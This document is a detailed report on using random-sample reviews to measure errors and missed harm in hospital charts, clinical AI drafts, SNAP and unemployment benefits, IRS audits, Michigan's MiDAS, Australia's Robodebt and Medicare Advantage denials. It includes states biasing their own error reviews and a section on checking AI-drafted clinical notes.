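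Hindsight is another source of error. Reviewers know how each case ended, and a bad outcome can look more predictable afterwards than it was. IHI avoids part of this problem by telling reviewers not to judge whether anyone could have prevented the harm. But they must still decide whether the treatment or the disease caused the harm, and knowing the outcome may influence that decision.

The Swedish version of the tool does ask whether each harm could have been prevented, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the results illustrate why IHI leaves the question out. Rutberg and colleagues classed 71 per cent of harms as preventable. However, 56 per cent of all harms were at grade 4, meaning prevention was more likely than not but a close call. Only 15 per cent were at grade 5 or 6. If hindsight had led reviewers to rate every grade 4 harm one grade too high, the true preventable share would be 15 per cent.

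When unpreventable harm is counted, readers can easily mistake a harm rate for an error rate. Physicians working for HHS OIG judged 43 per cent of the harms in the 2022 report preventable. Counting only those would have cut the share of patients harmed from 25 to 13 per cent. Griffin and Resar argue for counting unpreventable harm because it may become preventable, and because a definition that changed with medical progress would make comparisons over time meaningless. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* adds that staff often fail to recognise harm as harm because it is so routine.

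The capture rate also depends on how harm is defined. According to Fierce Healthcare, staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. A hospital that records only avoidable injuries could fairly object that its system was never meant to include known side effects. The low capture rates are therefore weaker evidence that staff conceal mistakes, but they are still good evidence that incident reports can't be used to measure how often patients are harmed.

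Chart reviewers also miss harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues expect the true rates to be higher than theirs, because studies in which observers watch care directly find more harm than chart reviews do. The 94.9 per cent from their single-hospital test has the same limit, because they compared the results with another review of records. For 40 of the 197 harmed patients in Linköping, the harm came to light only after they had gone home, so a reviewer who had seen nothing later than the day of discharge would have missed it.

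Reading the charts takes fairly little time. Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to allow at least three hours per reviewer and about half an hour for the physician every two weeks, or roughly 13 hours a month in total. At 20 minutes per chart, two nurses would have needed at most 640 hours between them to read the 960 Swedish charts, which is less than two and a half hours for each harm found. But 240 charts a year is under 1 per cent of the hospital's 32,000 annual admissions, so the review shows the hospital's rate of harm but leaves nearly all the harmed patients unidentified.

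### Automated triggers

Software can check every chart for some triggers, which would help find those patients. Classen had worked on computerised detection of drug-related harm at a hospital in Utah by 1991, well before IHI designed its manual version. A program can easily find a laboratory result such as an INR above 6 while the patient is still in hospital. The real-time monitoring systems in the 2025 HHS OIG review show that hospitals now get a substantial part of their information this way.

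People still have to confirm the harm, and many charts contain triggers. The Sicilian reviewers found at least one trigger in 37.9 per cent of charts but harm in only 6.6 per cent, so fewer than one in five charts with a trigger contained harm. If the same share of admissions at the Linköping hospital had triggers, software would flag about 12,000 a year, and one reviewer would need about 4,000 hours to check them at 20 minutes each. A hospital could use a shorter list of more reliable triggers, but it would miss more harm.

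Automation also removes some of what makes the manual method work. IHI argues in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* that the accuracy of the triggers matters less than the random sampling and structured review, because reviewers have several ways to come across harm. A nurse looking for the reason for a blood transfusion may notice an unrelated pressure sore, which a program that only matches laboratory values would miss.

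The two automated checks of discharge codes in Classen and colleagues' study show the risk of relying on the data that are easiest to process. The narrower check missed nearly everyone who had suffered harm. The broader one found almost half of them but also wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. Laboratory and drug records contain more clinical detail than discharge codes, so triggers based on those records may do better. A hospital can test this by continuing to review its monthly random sample and checking how many of the harms found there were flagged by the software.

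In December 2020, a US federal health agency introduced the Quality and Safety Review System, an expanded system that uses medical records to measure patient harm. One of its goals is to reduce manual entry by extracting data automatically. In a 2022 report, HHS OIG recommended that the agency assess whether this was feasible, which suggests that automation was still more of a goal than an established practice.

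### Reviewing the output of clinical AI

The chart reviews described above cover hospital stays from 2004 to 2018, before hospitals began using large language models to draft clinical notes. They did not measure AI failures, so their capture rates can't be applied to AI-drafted notes or AI readings of scans.

To track AI failures, an existing review would need a separate field for AI involvement as well as new triggers. Classen and colleagues sorted harm into types such as medication, infection, surgery and device failure. If an AI-drafted note contained the wrong dose and a patient received it, the overdose would appear under medication, with overdoses unrelated to AI. Reviewers could fill in the new field only if the chart showed which passages or readings came from software.

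When a program drafts the notes, the chart is also no longer independent evidence. Suppose the program writes that a patient has no allergies when the patient had mentioned one to penicillin, and the doctor signs the note. A reviewer who has only the chart will find nothing wrong. To detect such errors, the hospital would have to keep recordings or transcripts of consultations and compare them with the drafts for a random sample of visits. Large changes by the doctor could serve as a trigger for review, and reviewers could also check a random sample of the drafts that doctors signed unchanged.

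Twenty drafts a month would probably be too few. If 2 per cent of drafts contained a serious error, about two-thirds of 20-draft samples would include none. The hospital would need about 150 drafts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and about 4,800 to estimate the error rate to within a fifth of its value.

A missed tumour on a scan is a failure to act, and IHI's rules exclude most harm from such failures. The tumour may also take far longer than 30 days to be discovered. Reviewers of AI readings would have to count missed findings and follow patients for longer. They could use later cancer diagnoses as a trigger and have a radiologist reread the earlier scans. To limit hindsight bias, the hospital could mix those scans with scans of patients who stayed healthy, without telling the radiologist which are which.

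## Random-sample checks in benefits and tax administration

Like hospital chart reviewers, reviewers in some American benefit programmes start from a random sample of records. Hospital reviewers can judge only what someone wrote down, but benefit reviewers also interview the people concerned and check their answers with employers and banks. The main example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), supervises them. The current way of measuring errors dates from the early 1980s, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026).

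### From a sampled household to a national rate

Each month, a state draws about a twelfth of its yearly sample from a list of households that received benefits that month. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Part 275—Performance Reporting System*, recommend starting at a random point on the list and taking households at regular intervals. A state with at least 60,000 households in the programme must select 2,400 a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute its error rate on the grounds that the sample was small. It can't swap a household that is hard to review for an easier one.

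The reviewer must not know the household or have taken part in the original decision. After reading the file, the reviewer normally interviews a member of the household in person, looks at its documents, and contacts employers, banks or other outsiders if those are not enough. A household that refuses to cooperate loses its benefits. The reviewer then works out the correct benefit from the verified facts and compares it with the amount the state authorised. Small differences don't count towards the error rate. The threshold was $57 a month in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

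FNS staff re-review a random subsample, about 400 cases a year in a large state. FOX 5 New York's *USDA* reports that the states together review 50,000 cases a year and that USDA re-reviews about half of them. Federal reviewers start from the household's records and the state reviewer's notes, and can also interview people.

FNS uses the subsample to correct the state's figure. For overpayments, the formula in eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* is:

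corrected average = federal average in subsample + b × (state average in full sample − state average in subsample)

The averages are in dollars per household, and b measures how much the federal finding typically changes when the state's finding rises by a dollar. Suppose state reviewers found an average overpayment of $14 in the full sample and $12 in the subsample, while federal reviewers found $16 in the same subsample. If b is 0.9, the corrected average is 16 + 0.9 × (14 − 12), or $17.80. With an average benefit of $300, the overpayment rate is 5.9 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent based on the state's findings alone. The method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, with federal reviewers in the role of the human labellers and state reviewers in the role of the classifier.

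FNS also raises the error rate slightly if a state leaves more than 2 per cent of its required sample unfinished. A state that finished 90 per cent of its reviews, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, would have 0.16 points added. Suppose the finished reviews showed a 5 per cent error rate, but the households in the unfinished tenth had a rate of 30 per cent. The true rate would be 7.5 per cent, but the adjusted rate would be only 5.16 per cent.

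FNS calculates underpayments in the same way and adds the two rates together, so they don't cancel out. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 per cent of benefits, or $10.1 billion, down from 10.93 per cent the year before (USDA, 2025). The 2026 announcement gives only the combined total, which is more than taxpayers lost, because underpayments are money that households should have received. The total doesn't measure fraud either. Experts told CBS News that most payment errors are unintentional (*The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*).

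### Checking refusals

A review of payments can't find people whom an agency wrongly turned away. SNAP agencies therefore draw a second sample from their decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, with at least 680 or 800 cases a year in the largest states. This check is less thorough, because the reviewer mainly looks at whether the file supports the stated reason and contacts the household only in certain circumstances. The sample also leaves out people who withdrew their applications before the agency decided, including any who gave up because the process was too difficult.

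Unemployment insurance has a similar programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) describes as a weekly audit of paid and denied claims. It covers 52 state agencies. According to Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, each agency samples three kinds of denial separately: those about the claimant's past earnings, those about how the job ended, and those about continuing eligibility. The Department of Labor has published what appears to be a specimen report, for a "State ZZ", covering a year's denials:

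| Reason for denial | Denials | Cases reviewed | Wrongly denied (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | 24,304 | 128 | 11.55% (± 5.95) |
| How the job ended | 29,674 | 131 | 0.76% (± 1.48) |
| Continuing eligibility | 63,255 | 132 | 11.78% (± 5.92) |

A state with these results would have wrongly refused about 10,500 claims, an estimate based on only 391 reviews. That sample is large enough to show a serious problem in two of the three kinds of denial, but it would identify only about 30 of the wrongly refused claims. The 0.76 per cent rate in the middle row is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from one error in 131 cases. Its interval extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. A method better suited to such small counts would put the upper limit at about 4 per cent.

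The National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025) recommends using these data to find out how serious a state's improper denials are and where they arise. The better-known improper payment rate is defined in the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* as all overpayments plus underpayments. A wrongly refused claim involves no payment, so it doesn't appear to count. Michigan's rate was 21 per cent in 2025, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, but that figure doesn't measure how many eligible workers received nothing.

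### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects some tax returns for audit at random and others by computerised screening, according to its *Compliance presence*. Screening selects only returns that trigger a flag, so it finds more errors per audit but can't show how much tax people underpay overall.

The IRS conducts its random audits through the National Research Program, which it launched in 2001. The program's first study covered about 46,000 returns and oversampled high-income returns so that researchers could draw conclusions about that group. It was the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. From 2007, the IRS planned to examine about 13,000 individual returns a year and combine the results over three-year periods. It also wanted better tools for choosing ordinary audits,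 as Accounting Today's *IRS to Kick Off Compliance Study* reported. If the IRS learned only from screened audits, it would get better at finding the kinds of evasion it already suspected but might never discover other kinds.

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate part of the tax gap, which is the tax that people and companies owe but don't pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the gap at an average of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15 per cent of the tax owed. Late payments and enforcement reduced this to $428 billion. The figures were about eight years old when GAO published them.

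Even a random audit can miss unreported income. The IRS statistically adjusts its audit results for what examiners failed to detect, and GAO reports that the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate. Much of the estimate therefore depends on assumptions about what examiners miss. According to Western CPE, which trains accountants, a working paper found that the richest 1 per cent of households failed to report 21 per cent of their income, and that 6 of those 21 percentage points involved schemes too sophisticated for random audits to detect.

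The IRS recently piloted an AI method to select taxpayers for audits, but GAO found that the agency had not documented key parts of it. Software can choose a sample without biasing the estimate, as Pinterest's does, but only if every return has a known chance of selection. Without the documentation, outsiders cannot easily check whether the IRS meets this condition.

Staff cuts may also make random audits harder to defend, since many of them will find little or no unpaid tax. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS's enforcement arm lost about 5,000 employees going into 2026 and was on track to cut another 5,000. Treasury officials pointed out that enforcement revenue rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of the fiscal year, but revenue also depends on which returns auditors choose, so the increase doesn't mean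 people are paying more of what they owe.

### What the checks depend on

All three programmes start from a nearly complete list of cases, because everyone who receives a benefit or files a return is on record, but the gaps can still matter. SNAP's sample leaves out households under investigation for deliberate violations and some that are appealing against a decision. People who appeal probably have more errors in their cases than others, but the sample can't confirm this. The tax audits leave out anyone who never filed a return.

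Reviewers also need legal power to check the facts. SNAP households must answer reviewers' questions, and each state must give FNS complete access to its records and computer systems, including remote access. A company that reviews chatbot conversations normally has no such power over its users. If a user writes that they stopped taking a medicine, the company can't visit them to check whether that is true.

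SNAP reviewers also have the advantage that the programme's rules determine the correct benefit, so two trained reviewers with the same facts should arrive at the same amount. Few chatbot replies have a single correct version. However, the threshold above which a SNAP discrepancy counts as an error has changed several times. FNS raised it from $25 to $50 in 2012, Congress reset it to $37 for 2014, and it has since risen with food prices. A $40 overpayment would have counted as an error in 2011 and 2014 but not in 2013 or 2025, so comparisons of error rates over long periods have to allow for these changes.

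### How states biased their own reviews

States look for errors in SNAP payments and can lose money if they find too many. They could also once earn bonuses for accuracy. Between 2004 and 2015, FNS awarded more than $220 million in bonuses and imposed almost $27 million in penalties, according to *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, the USDA Office of Inspector General's September 2015 audit of eight states. In all eight, the auditors found that consultants, internal committees or both had helped to reduce or remove errors identified by the state's own reviewers.

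The consultants taught reviewers to give extra scrutiny only to cases with an error. If the state had overpaid a household, the reviewer might ask for more payslips, hoping that averaging over a longer period would lower the household's calculated income and justify a larger benefit. Reviewers also searched for expenses the household had never claimed, although FNS policy forbids seeking such information to offset an error. In one case, a committee reduced a $164 overpayment to $84 after a consultant suggested averaging child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs.

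A reviewer who double-checks only the reported errors will remove false alarms without finding any of the errors missed the first time. The reported error rate will therefore fall even if every correction is honest, though any one of these extra checks might seem reasonable.

The size of the effect is less certain. In seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55 per cent between the year before and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. FNS objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The comparison is also weak evidence because states may be more likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, and their rates might then have fallen anyway. The states' own notes are better evidence, though they show a smaller effect. Reviewers in one state used the techniques to cut the reported rate from 3.86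 to 3.45 per cent, and a committee, apparently in the same state, then cut it to 2.91. Together they cut the rate by about a quarter, though the notes may not cover everything the reviewers did.

The federal re-review should have caught this, but it relied heavily on the states' files. If a state reviewer had added an unclaimed expense to the file and a federal reviewer accepted it, both would have reached the same wrong benefit amount, and the correction formula, which relies on differences between the two reviews, would have missed the error. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that the alleged practices in Wisconsin included leaving verifying information out of the documents shown to USDA. In the ten years before the audit, FNS had fully reviewed the quality control process in only three of the eight states.

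The published error rates contained warning signs. Eight states reported rates of 1.16 per cent or lower in fiscal year 2014, and seven of them had been clients of the same consulting firm, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. Quality control staff in three of the audited states objected to the consultants' practices, and federal investigators followed up concerns from state employees and others, according to the Department of Justice. Staff reports therefore helped to expose bias in a system designed to avoid relying on them.

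FNS began its own review in 2014 and found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies. It could not calculate a national payment error rate for fiscal year 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. The consultant and her firm paid $751,571 to settle allegations that they had caused states to submit false data, according to the Department of Justice's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*. Several states also settled. In 2021, Tennessee agreed to pay nearly $7 million in the ninth settlement, which brought the total above $67 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021).

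Under stricter rules, a state must now notify FNS before it hires a contractor for quality control, and FNS staff can attend the contractor's training sessions and any discussion of a sampled case. These measures address what happened before 2015, but the underlying conflict of interest remains because the states still do the first review. A National Academy panel recommended in 1987 that federal staff do all the reviews, and in 2015 the inspector general asked FNS to consider using federal staff or an independent third party.

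### Higher stakes under the 2025 law

Under H.R. 1, the tax and spending law of July 2025, states with a SNAP error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of their benefits, in most cases from 1 October 2027. The federal government has until now paid the full cost. Under the older penalty formula, a state with $2 billion in annual benefits and a 10 per cent error rate would owe $8 million, and only after a second consecutive year well above the national average. Under the new law, it would owe between $100 million and $300 million a year. States therefore have a much stronger incentive to hide errors than when four of them received bonuses totalling about $15 million soon after hiring consultants.

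Chance can also greatly affect what a state pays. States review about 1,000 cases a year on average, and some have questioned whether such samples are representative, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. Suppose a state pays one household in ten the wrong amount, and each error equals 60 per cent of the average benefit. Its true error rate is 6 per cent, but a sample of 1,020 cases could easily give a rate anywhere from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, even before the federal correction adds more uncertainty. The older penalty applied only if there was a 95 per cent probability that the state had exceeded the limit. The new charge, as USDA describes it, depends simply on whether the measured rate reaches 6 per cent.

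The law gives some states a reason to keep their error rates high. A state can delay the new payments if its rate is about 13.34 per cent or more (1.5 times the rate must exceed 20 per cent), according to Ballotpedia. A state just below that threshold could owe hundreds of millions of dollars while a state just above it pays nothing for another year or two. Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York lost the delay because their rates fell, according to Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure*.

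The same commentary claims that officials in New Mexico admitted slowing efforts to tighten checks, and that whistleblowers in Maryland accuse officials of deliberately leaving errors uncorrected. These claims come from a critic of the programme and need independent confirmation. Maryland's rate did not stay above the line, even if officials tried to keep it there.

A state can also lower its payment error rate by turning away households with complicated or unstable incomes. Wrongful refusals count towards the separate error rate for denials, which doesn't affect the new charge. Telling whether states are improving their decisions or just refusing more people requires comparing the two rates.

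It is too early to see the law's effect on error rates. The 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies. The 2026 rates are due by the end of June 2027, and Grocery Dive reports that states can choose which of the two years' rates determines their first payments.

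### Errors made by software

The headline figures for these programmes do not separate software errors from errors by staff or claimants. The tax gap measures what taxpayers fail to pay, not mistakes by the IRS. The error rate for unemployment benefits combines all overpayments and underpayments, and the SNAP error rate combines fraud, recipients' mistakes and agency errors.

SNAP reviewers must record whether the agency or the household caused each discrepancy, but a miscalculation by the agency's software and a typing mistake by its staff both count as agency-caused. Reviewers must leave out of the error rate any difference that results when a state correctly processes wrong information from certain federal sources, and any error that results from applying a new federal rule during its first 120 days. Agencies may be reprogramming their systems in that period, so the rate could miss new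 software faults when they are most likely to appear.

Reviewers could separate software faults from other agency errors by entering the verified facts into the agency's system. If the system still calculates the wrong benefit, the fault is in the program or its settings. If it calculates the right one, the original information was wrong or someone mishandled it. Even one confirmed software fault would justify searching beyond the sample, because the program has probably made the same mistake for every household in the same circumstances.

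## Re-examining automated decisions: Michigan, Robodebt and Medicare Advantage

Michigan and Australia both had to reopen large numbers of past decisions after automated systems wrongly demanded money from people who had claimed benefits. People in both places could appeal from the start, but an appeal is a form of passive reporting, because nobody re-examines a decision unless the person affected objects. The later reviews give some idea of how many errors the appeals missed. For American health insurers, federal inspectors read a random sample of refusals instead of reopening them all.

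### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with wage records from employers. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but many wage records covered a whole quarter, so the agency spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks.

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and correctly claims $300 a week in unemployment benefits for the other eight. Averaging the pay over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the records appear to show that the claimant earned $500 in each of those eight weeks and didn't report it.

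When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the factual basis for the suspicion, according to Midpage's summary of a federal appeals ruling (2019). Claimants who did not return it or who chose certain answers were found to have committed fraud, according to Justia's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). In many cases no staff member checked the result. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, which in the example would be $2,400 plus $9,600, before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

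### Why the first batch did not predict the rest

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases in August 2015. By then MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined a first batch with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Of the 22,427 findings reviewed, the agency upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, or 93 per cent (Associated Press, 2017).

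This was the error rate for the first batch, which consisted of cases the computer had decided alone, but many people took it as the rate for the whole system. Staff had played some part in most of the other cases, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published its final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and MIRS News Service supplied the exact total of reversals.

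| Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, computer only | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017, some staff involvement, unfinished | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final, computer only | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| Final, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
| Final, all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The two final percentages work out to about 44,100 reversals, which matches the reported total apart from rounding. Applying the first batch's rate to all 62,784 cases would have given about 58,700, which is roughly a third too high.

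Staff involvement explains most of the difference, but the rate also fell among cases the computer decided alone. If the 40,195 computer-decided cases include the whole first batch, the agency reversed only about 74 per cent of the remaining 17,768. It may have started with the easiest cases to overturn, but its releases don't explain the order. Reviewers can use a first batch to predict the rest only if they draw it at random. A random sample of 400 cases from each of the two groups, weighted by group size, would have put the overall rate at 70 per cent, give or take 3 points.

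The number of cases is uncertain. The final review covered 62,784 cases that people had not appealed, and the agency counted another 4,955 that had been settled on appeal. The total of 67,739 is about 14,000 more than the original 53,633. The final review may have included findings in which MiDAS played a smaller part, but the agency did not reconcile the two totals.

### What a reversal meant

In the unfinished review of May 2017, 72 per cent of reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. The Department of Labor had disallowed this use of averages, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to provide. In 15 per cent of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. In 5 per cent, there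 had been no overpayment.

Staff had been involved in all of these cases to some degree. An investigator who works from the same averaged wages as the software can easily reach the same wrong conclusion, which helps explain why 44 per cent of the findings were still reversed. The comparison with the 85 per cent reversal rate for computer-only cases is also imperfect, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random.

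The agency said in August that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the May figures. Where the agency had only a quarterly total, it could not know whether someone had worked in the weeks they claimed for. The August statement covers many more cases, so both may be true, but outsiders could not check. The agency was judging its own mistakes and would have to refund money for each one it admitted. Its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. No independent reviewer is known to have re-read the roughly 6,000 computer-only findings that the agency upheld.

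The review was also limited to accusations of fraud. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), Michigan's Auditor General found that judges had sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud. The agency's non-fraud decisions may also have included many errors, but the agency did not reopen them.

### What Michigan's appeals had already shown

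The final review covered 62,784 cases, all involving people who had not appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases the agency counted, or about 7 per cent. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, they overturned at most a tenth of the wrongful findings, using the agency's own reversals to count the rest.

The Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges hearing appeals had affirmed only 8 per cent of the computer's fraud findings, dismissed 64 per cent and returned 22 per cent to the agency for another look, according to Associated Press. FOX 17 presented the other 92 per cent as cases in which the claimant was presumed innocent. A dismissal can rest on procedure, however, so these figures don't give an error rate. They were still a strong reason to check the findings that nobody had appealed.

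The results also came slowly. The backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, a year and a half after MiDAS started.

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes the case of Teddy Broe, who collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014, the agency found him ineligible and sent its messages to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended. It assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest, took his tax refunds in May 2015, and at first rejected his appeal as too late. FOX 17 (2016) reported that an April 2016 audit found the agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

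Appealing on time did not necessarily help. Grant Bauserman protested promptly when the agency demanded $19,910. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was open. He sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. Both men eventually got their money back, but correcting their files did not help other people accused under the same rules.

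### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of average over a longer period. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the government began comparing the earnings people had reported with their annual income from the tax office, and in 2016 it automated the process and greatly expanded it. If the figures differed and the person did not provide payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

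A student might receive benefits from July to December, then start a job and earn A$26,000 by the end of June, when the Australian tax year closes. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The calculation is reliable only for someone who earned about the same all year, and people with steady earnings are less likely to need benefits for part of it. Averaging over a year is also more prone to error than averaging over a quarter, as Michigan did, because a year is more likely to include both work and unemployment.

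People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. He held that Centrelink had to establish what the person had earned in each fortnight, and that the person did not have to prove the debt wrong.

These rulings changed the outcome for the people who had appealed. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and they did not bind Centrelink in other cases, so Centrelink could recalculate one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. Centrelink could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where a published ruling would have drawn attention to the legal question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, criticised the government for not appealing.

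Lawsuits could also end without a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. After Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, and the court never decided the question. In November 2019, in a second test case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone.

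The government could then search its records for debts that rested on averaging, which was much simpler than establishing what each person had earned years earlier. According to Justice Bernard Murphy's judgment approving a class action settlement, *Prygodich v Commonwealth* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

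These totals count debts that had no lawful basis. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, as in Michigan, but income averaging could not show which people or by how much. The tribunal had identified the fault more than two years before the scheme stopped, but nobody with power over the scheme had to apply its decision in one case to the others. More appeals of the same kind might therefore have corrected more debts without ending the scheme.

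### A random sample of insurers' refusals

Under Medicare Advantage, the federal Medicare programme pays private insurers a fixed sum for each patient they enrol. An insurer keeps more of the money if it refuses care, so the government has reason to check refusals. Many services need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve them before treatment.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80 per cent of patients in these plans. Inspectors asked the insurers for a list of every denial they had issued in the first week of June 2019. From 282,830 denials, they drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. After they removed ineligible cases, such as duplicate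 bills, 247 and 183 remained.

The Medicare Advantage investigators sampled fewer cases from insurers with many denials, to limit those insurers' paperwork, and used weights to correct for this. Each sampled prior authorisation denial from the two largest groups of denials represented about 104 cases, while each one from the nine smallest insurers represented about 21.

Coding specialists checked each file against Medicare's rules. Where the answer depended on medical need, a doctor also read the patient's records. If the doctor thought the service was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the case counted against the insurer, but if the doctor thought it unnecessary, the case normally ended there. As in the food-benefit reviews, this one-sided check makes the estimate more likely to be too low than too high.

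Of the prior authorisation requests denied, 13.3 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3). That is about 1,630 requests in one week, or roughly 85,000 in a year if the week was typical. Of the payment requests denied, 18.1 per cent met the rules (11.7 to 26.8), or about 29,000 in the week.

The inspectors found two common causes of the prior authorisation denials. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare did not have. One refused an MRI scan to a 69-year-old whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall, because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The doctors on the panel pointed out that an X-ray might not show damage to muscles and ligaments, and that waiting could make the injury worse. Another insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling, because the patient had received a cane within the past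 five years. In other cases, insurers demanded documents they did not need or already had.

Even after reading the files, the inspectors could not tell whether all of these denials broke the rules. Medicare lets insurers use internal criteria that are no more restrictive than its own, but its guidance did not clearly define "more restrictive". The 13 per cent is the share of refused requests that ordinary Medicare would probably have approved.

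### Refusals that nobody appealed

The sample also gives a rough capture rate for corrections by the insurers. Of all prior authorisation denials, 13.3 per cent were in cases that met the coverage rules, and 2.8 per cent were in such cases and reversed within three months. Insurers had therefore corrected about a fifth of the denials that met the rules, mostly after an appeal. Both percentages come from few cases, so the true share could be well above or below a fifth. Insurers reversed every appealed denial in the sample that met the rules, so the main weakness was that most patients and doctors never appealed.

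Most denials still go unchallenged, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials in 2019 and 11.5 per cent in 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, and fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, while about 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

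The overturn rate on appeal was already above 80 per cent in 2019, but the inspectors' random sample for that year found that 13 per cent of denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF notes that a successful appeal can mean either that the insurer should have approved the request at once or that the original paperwork was incomplete. Counting successful appeals would miss most wrong denials, while applying the success rate to all denials would exaggerate the problem about sixfold.

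In June 2026, the inspectors published two further reviews, covering 19 insurers with 29.3 million patients. They analysed the insurers' data on requests, denials and appeals but did not read a sample of files. One review, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), deals with admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients often recover after leaving hospital. PALTmed (2026), a professional association for care in such facilities, summarises the results for June 2024: insurers refused 12 per cent of requests, patients or providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

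About 17 per cent of refusals were overturned. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 17 per cent, if none of the unappealed refusals was wrong, to 99 per cent, if all of them were. Reviewing a random sample of 100 unappealed files would narrow that range to about 20 percentage points or less. The inspectors acknowledged that their data could not show whether individual denials were inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive.

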